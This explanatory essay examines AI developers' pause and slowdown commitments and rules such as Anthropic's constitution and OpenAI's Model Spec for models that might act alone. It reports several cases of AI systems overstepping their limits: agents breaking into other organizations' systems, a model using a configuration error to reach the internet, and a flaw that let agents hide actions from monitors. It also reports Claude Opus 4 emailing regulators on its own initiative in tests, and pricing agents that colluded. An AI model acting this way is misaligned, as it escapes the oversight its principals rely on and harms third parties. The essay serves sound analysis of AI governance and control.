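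People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in this way, and that he should hold the company to it. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up and ignore any later change of mind, so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic, however, could change its commitments by publishing a new version of the policy.

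The pledge turned out not to be a commitment, because a commitment has to hold even when breaking it looks better. Even so, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the pledge led the company to adopt stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own, an idea that lawmakers in California and New York then put into law. But he thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. People may have worked for Anthropic, or held back from criticizing it, because they believed the pledge. Paul Christiano's test would be to ask how they would have treated the company if they had known it would withdraw the pledge when it became inconvenient.

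### Stopping after something goes wrong

In 2026, AI agents built by several companies exceeded their authorization, in some cases by gaining access to other organizations' computer systems. In response, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found, then resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

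OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals, so a developer can evidently stop alone in the middle of a race. But a company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits and new regulations, and stopping protected OpenAI as well as everyone else. It would have less reason to stop for a model that worked as intended and was dangerous mainly to the rest of the world. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

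### One step alone and two with others

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun people's ability to control them. He links to an open letter from July that was already titled "Pacing the frontier". He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

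Amodei proposes three steps that differ in who has to agree to them. First, Anthropic committed immediately, and alone, to giving a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He says some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Third, he wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

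This division of the work is sensible because Anthropic loses little by letting evaluators in alone, but might lose its lead by slowing down alone. Evaluators would also make the second step easier, because companies that promise one another to slow down need some way to check that the others are doing so. Altman said that OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

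Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of employees. In December, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomed the arrangement but complained that the companies weren't giving evaluators everything the promise implied because they had intellectual property to protect, a difficulty that arms inspections also face.

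On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work hadn't progressed enough. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he called this a precaution rather than a response to any incident. The company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and was moving more than a hundred others.

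So Anthropic did hold back without an accident to force it, nine months after dropping its promise to do so. But the delay doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Smaller research projects continued, and it had announced two new models earlier in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to ruin the company. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. If nobody does, January will be a harder test, because Anthropic will lose more of its position with each further extension.

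Amodei's figures roughly indicate how much more restraint a company favours when its rivals must share it. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new, more capable model in research meant to improve the next generation. He wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore accepting alone about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept along with everyone else. This can be a consistent position, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying more in the meantime. But the gap suggests that voluntary action by one company will fall well short of what the company itself thinks is needed.

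Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explains how he expects one company's example to spread, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once, and that this is a bad tradeoff for anyone who thinks even its best practices are woefully inadequate.

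Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would be delayed, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. This promise has no exception for what rivals do, but it takes effect only if Anthropic changes its mind, and thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong. Thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If so, his main objection is to pausing alone; otherwise, no treaty could satisfy him, however well enforced.

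### Who can hold them to it

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objected to the whole approach. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Even a company that kept every promise would still be deciding for everyone else how much danger was acceptable.

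The American government has mostly left that decision with the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies committed themselves whether or not any law required it, but the controls and audits they promised are a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind would be.

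According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", and Trump also refused. The US and Chinese governments did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

California's law SB 53 goes further than the accord. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. But each company writes its own framework. Thezvi says Anthropic wrote one document for the law alongside its real policy, and he expects a company could satisfy the letter of such rules while ignoring their purpose.

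| Commitment | Depends on rivals? | Can outsiders enforce it? | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause (2018) | Yes, on a careful rival getting close to AGI | No | Missing from the new principles |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023) | Hardly | No | Removed |
| Anthropic's policy on holding back (2026) | Yes, on having a significant lead | No | In force |
| Access for outside evaluators (2026) | No | No | Under way, with disputed limits |
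| Anthropic's 14-day wait (2026) | No | No | On trial |
| White House accord (2026) | No | No | Signed |
| Published frameworks under SB 53 | No | Yes | In force |

Anthropic's pledge to pause was the most demanding of the promises that don't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic has removed it. Most of the others concern openness or delays of a few weeks. Outsiders can enforce only one commitment, which requires a developer to follow rules it wrote itself.

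Amodei's proposed law would change this. It would require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and let regulators block the training or use of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that critics found this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under either law, a careful company would no longer have to choose between safety and its competitive position, at least relative to its American rivals. Punto Informatico says legislation may be more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but Trump could veto it.

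### Rules for a model that could act alone

An AI system with access to email, files and money can also do something drastic without anyone's agreement. Developers have to decide what a model should do when drastic action appears justified, even though the incidents of 2026 don't show that AI agents overstep because they have weighed the consequences and judged them good.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, parts of which Joe Carlsmith wrote, allows Claude to disagree with the people it works for, including Anthropic. Claude can raise concerns, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorization or refuse to take part, as a conscientious objector would. It should not lie to them, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down. During the current period of AI development, Anthropic wants Claude to put this kind of safety ahead of its other values, including its broader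 ethics.

One reason is that Claude often knows little about the situation. It may see a few documents from a long dispute, with no way to check who sent them, and it usually can't take a day to think or ask a trusted colleague. People also try to manipulate it with false stories, impersonation and clever arguments, so Anthropic wants Claude to treat a persuasive case for violating basic moral norms as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

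Another reason is that every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Suppose 1,000 copies face similar situations, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to intervene. If their errors were independent, about 50 copies would intervene, and people could compare them with the 950 or so that didn't. If their errors were identical, there would be a 95% chance that no copy intervened and a 5% chance that all 1,000 did. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous interventions would be much harder to contain, and no copy would disagree with the others.

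Anthropic makes a few prohibitions absolute, including one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to prevent such weapons by any means available. Claude should respect them even if doing so means that someone will later retrain it to violate them. It can always comply by refusing, whereas a system told to minimize the number of attacks in the world could justify seizing a laboratory.

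The constitution also deals with a developer that tries to take control of the world. In the past, anyone seizing power illegitimately needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to go along with it, and AI could make their help unnecessary. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands needed to seize power, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If this worked, a company planning a pivotal act would have to overcome its own model's refusal. But while soldiers might each refuse for a different reason, a million copies of one model could all be won over by persuading or retraining that model.

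OpenAI reaches similar conclusions more directly in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec. It must not make itself an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. It may use OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity to interpret the rules, but it should never act solely to benefit humanity unless someone tells it to. OpenAI explains that a model with broader goals might report people to the authorities or stage a coup to install a fairer leader. The company also wants agents to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and take particular care with side effects that are hard to reverse.

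The two companies therefore differ more about what should motivate their models than about how the models should act. Anthropic hopes that Claude will care about the world and still refrain from acting alone. OpenAI doesn't want its models to have independent goals that they would need to restrain. Neither company obtained the public's authorization for its rules, and a model doesn't provide that authorization by deferring to its developer.

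### The bystander objection

Suppose a pharmaceutical company asks a model to prepare a report, and the model finds that someone has deleted patient deaths from the data. It can point this out and refuse to continue. If a manager then tells it to stop asking questions and gives the work to someone else, patients may die, even though the model had the evidence and could have emailed a regulator. A good human employee might well have done so. In hindsight, the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans and didn't raise the alarm look worse than anyone who reported him would have.

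Anthropic accepts in its constitution for Claude that Claude might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, after exhausting other options. For now it wants Claude to basically rule this out, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes would be serious, and society has no established way of handling such reports. Anthropic also admits that an AI that never escapes human control will sometimes stay under it when escaping would have done good. It accepts this because nobody can yet reliably check an AI's motives.

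The danger of mistakes is easy to underestimate when serious wrongdoing is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model handles a million tasks and that 100 of them involve a serious crime. It recognizes 90% of the crimes and wrongly suspects a crime in only one in a thousand of the other tasks:

> Crimes reported: 100 × 0.9 = 90
>
> False accusations: 999,900 × 0.001 = about 1,000

Only about one report in twelve would be correct, even though the model judges innocent tasks correctly 99.9% of the time. Anyone who learned which evidence triggers a report could also fabricate it to have a rival investigated. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when test instructions urged it to take initiative, sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about wrongdoing that the testers had made up.

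These figures are a stronger argument against acting on a suspicion than against reporting it. A thousand false alarms would be tolerable if an office checked them before anyone suffered, but not if the model froze bank accounts in response. The constitution allows Claude to use a reporting channel if someone with the authority has approved it, so employers and legislators could close much of the gap by deciding in advance who should receive a model's concerns. The objection still holds if the person committing the crime controls the channel.

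The argument for restraint holds even if the model is right. Claude might have excellent evidence that the people around it lack, and that would persuade them if they had it. Anthropic still wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. Estlund makes a similar demand of experts who claim a right to rule.

### Optimizing and taking part

A model that obeys all these rules can still contribute to harm through its combined effect with other models. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three AI reservation services competing for restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each makes phantom bookings to keep its users' options open, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each service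 did what its users asked and none did anything drastic. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how phantom bookings can cause this. If 60 parties want 60 tables and an assistant holds two for each party, the first 30 parties take all the tables, leaving 30 tables unused and the other 30 parties without one.

Trivedi and colleagues blame this on how developers train AI. In the usual mathematical model, taking an action a in a state s leads to a new state s′ with a certain probability. Training looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward while those probabilities stay fixed. But after a developer releases the system, people, institutions and other AI systems notice what it does and change their behaviour. The probabilities then depend on the policy:

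> In training: P(s′ | s, a)
>
> After release: P_π(s′ | s, a)

Trivedi and colleagues call optimizing alone "self-undermining" because the more aggressively a system exploits a past pattern, the more reason others have to change it. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on one stable arrangement rather than another, and argue that no single system can carry out this process for everyone else.

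The paper argues that even a superintelligence could not predict how everyone would respond, because its release would create situations with no precedent in its training data, people would react to the predictions themselves, and there are far too many combinations of possible responses to calculate. These are good reasons to expect large errors, but they don't prove that prediction is impossible, and the paper itself describes the responses as "predictable in kind". A system might foresee enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

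The other half of their argument would apply even if prediction were perfect. In an open society, people affected by an important decision can contribute what they know, contest the result and demand reasons. A system that calculates the right answer and imposes it removes those opportunities. It would also have to choose among values that people reasonably dispute, and it might change what people want while supposedly satisfying them. This is close to the view that those affected must have a say, but Trivedi and colleagues add the practical claim that arrangements stop working when people consider them illegitimate and so resist or abandon them. That is plausible as long as people are able to resist, but if a system were powerful enough to override them, only the moral objection would remain.

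Some critics would prefer one well-aligned system to many competing ones, which might collude or race. Trivedi and colleagues agree that having many actors guarantees nothing, but reply that even a single system would have to operate among people and institutions that respond to it, and if its alignment were slightly wrong, nothing else would catch the error. Competition, which others expect to eliminate uncooperative systems, tends to do so when the same parties deal repeatedly, can recognize one another and can punish cheating. But AI agents are often anonymous, and in experiments, pricing agents have settled on high prices without anyone telling them to collude. Trivedi and colleagues rely on such results from other researchers and report no experiments themselves, so it remains unknown how often optimizing alone would fail.

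The paper calls on developers to test models against parties that adapt, design the institutions in which AI agents will deal with one another, and preserve people's ability to decide. That ability matters for the rules Anthropic and OpenAI have written, because a model that defers to people relies on their judgment. In another of the paper's examples, junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI has already annotated, while their senior colleagues get out of practice. Both groups still have the authority to overrule the AI, but they become less able to tell when they should.
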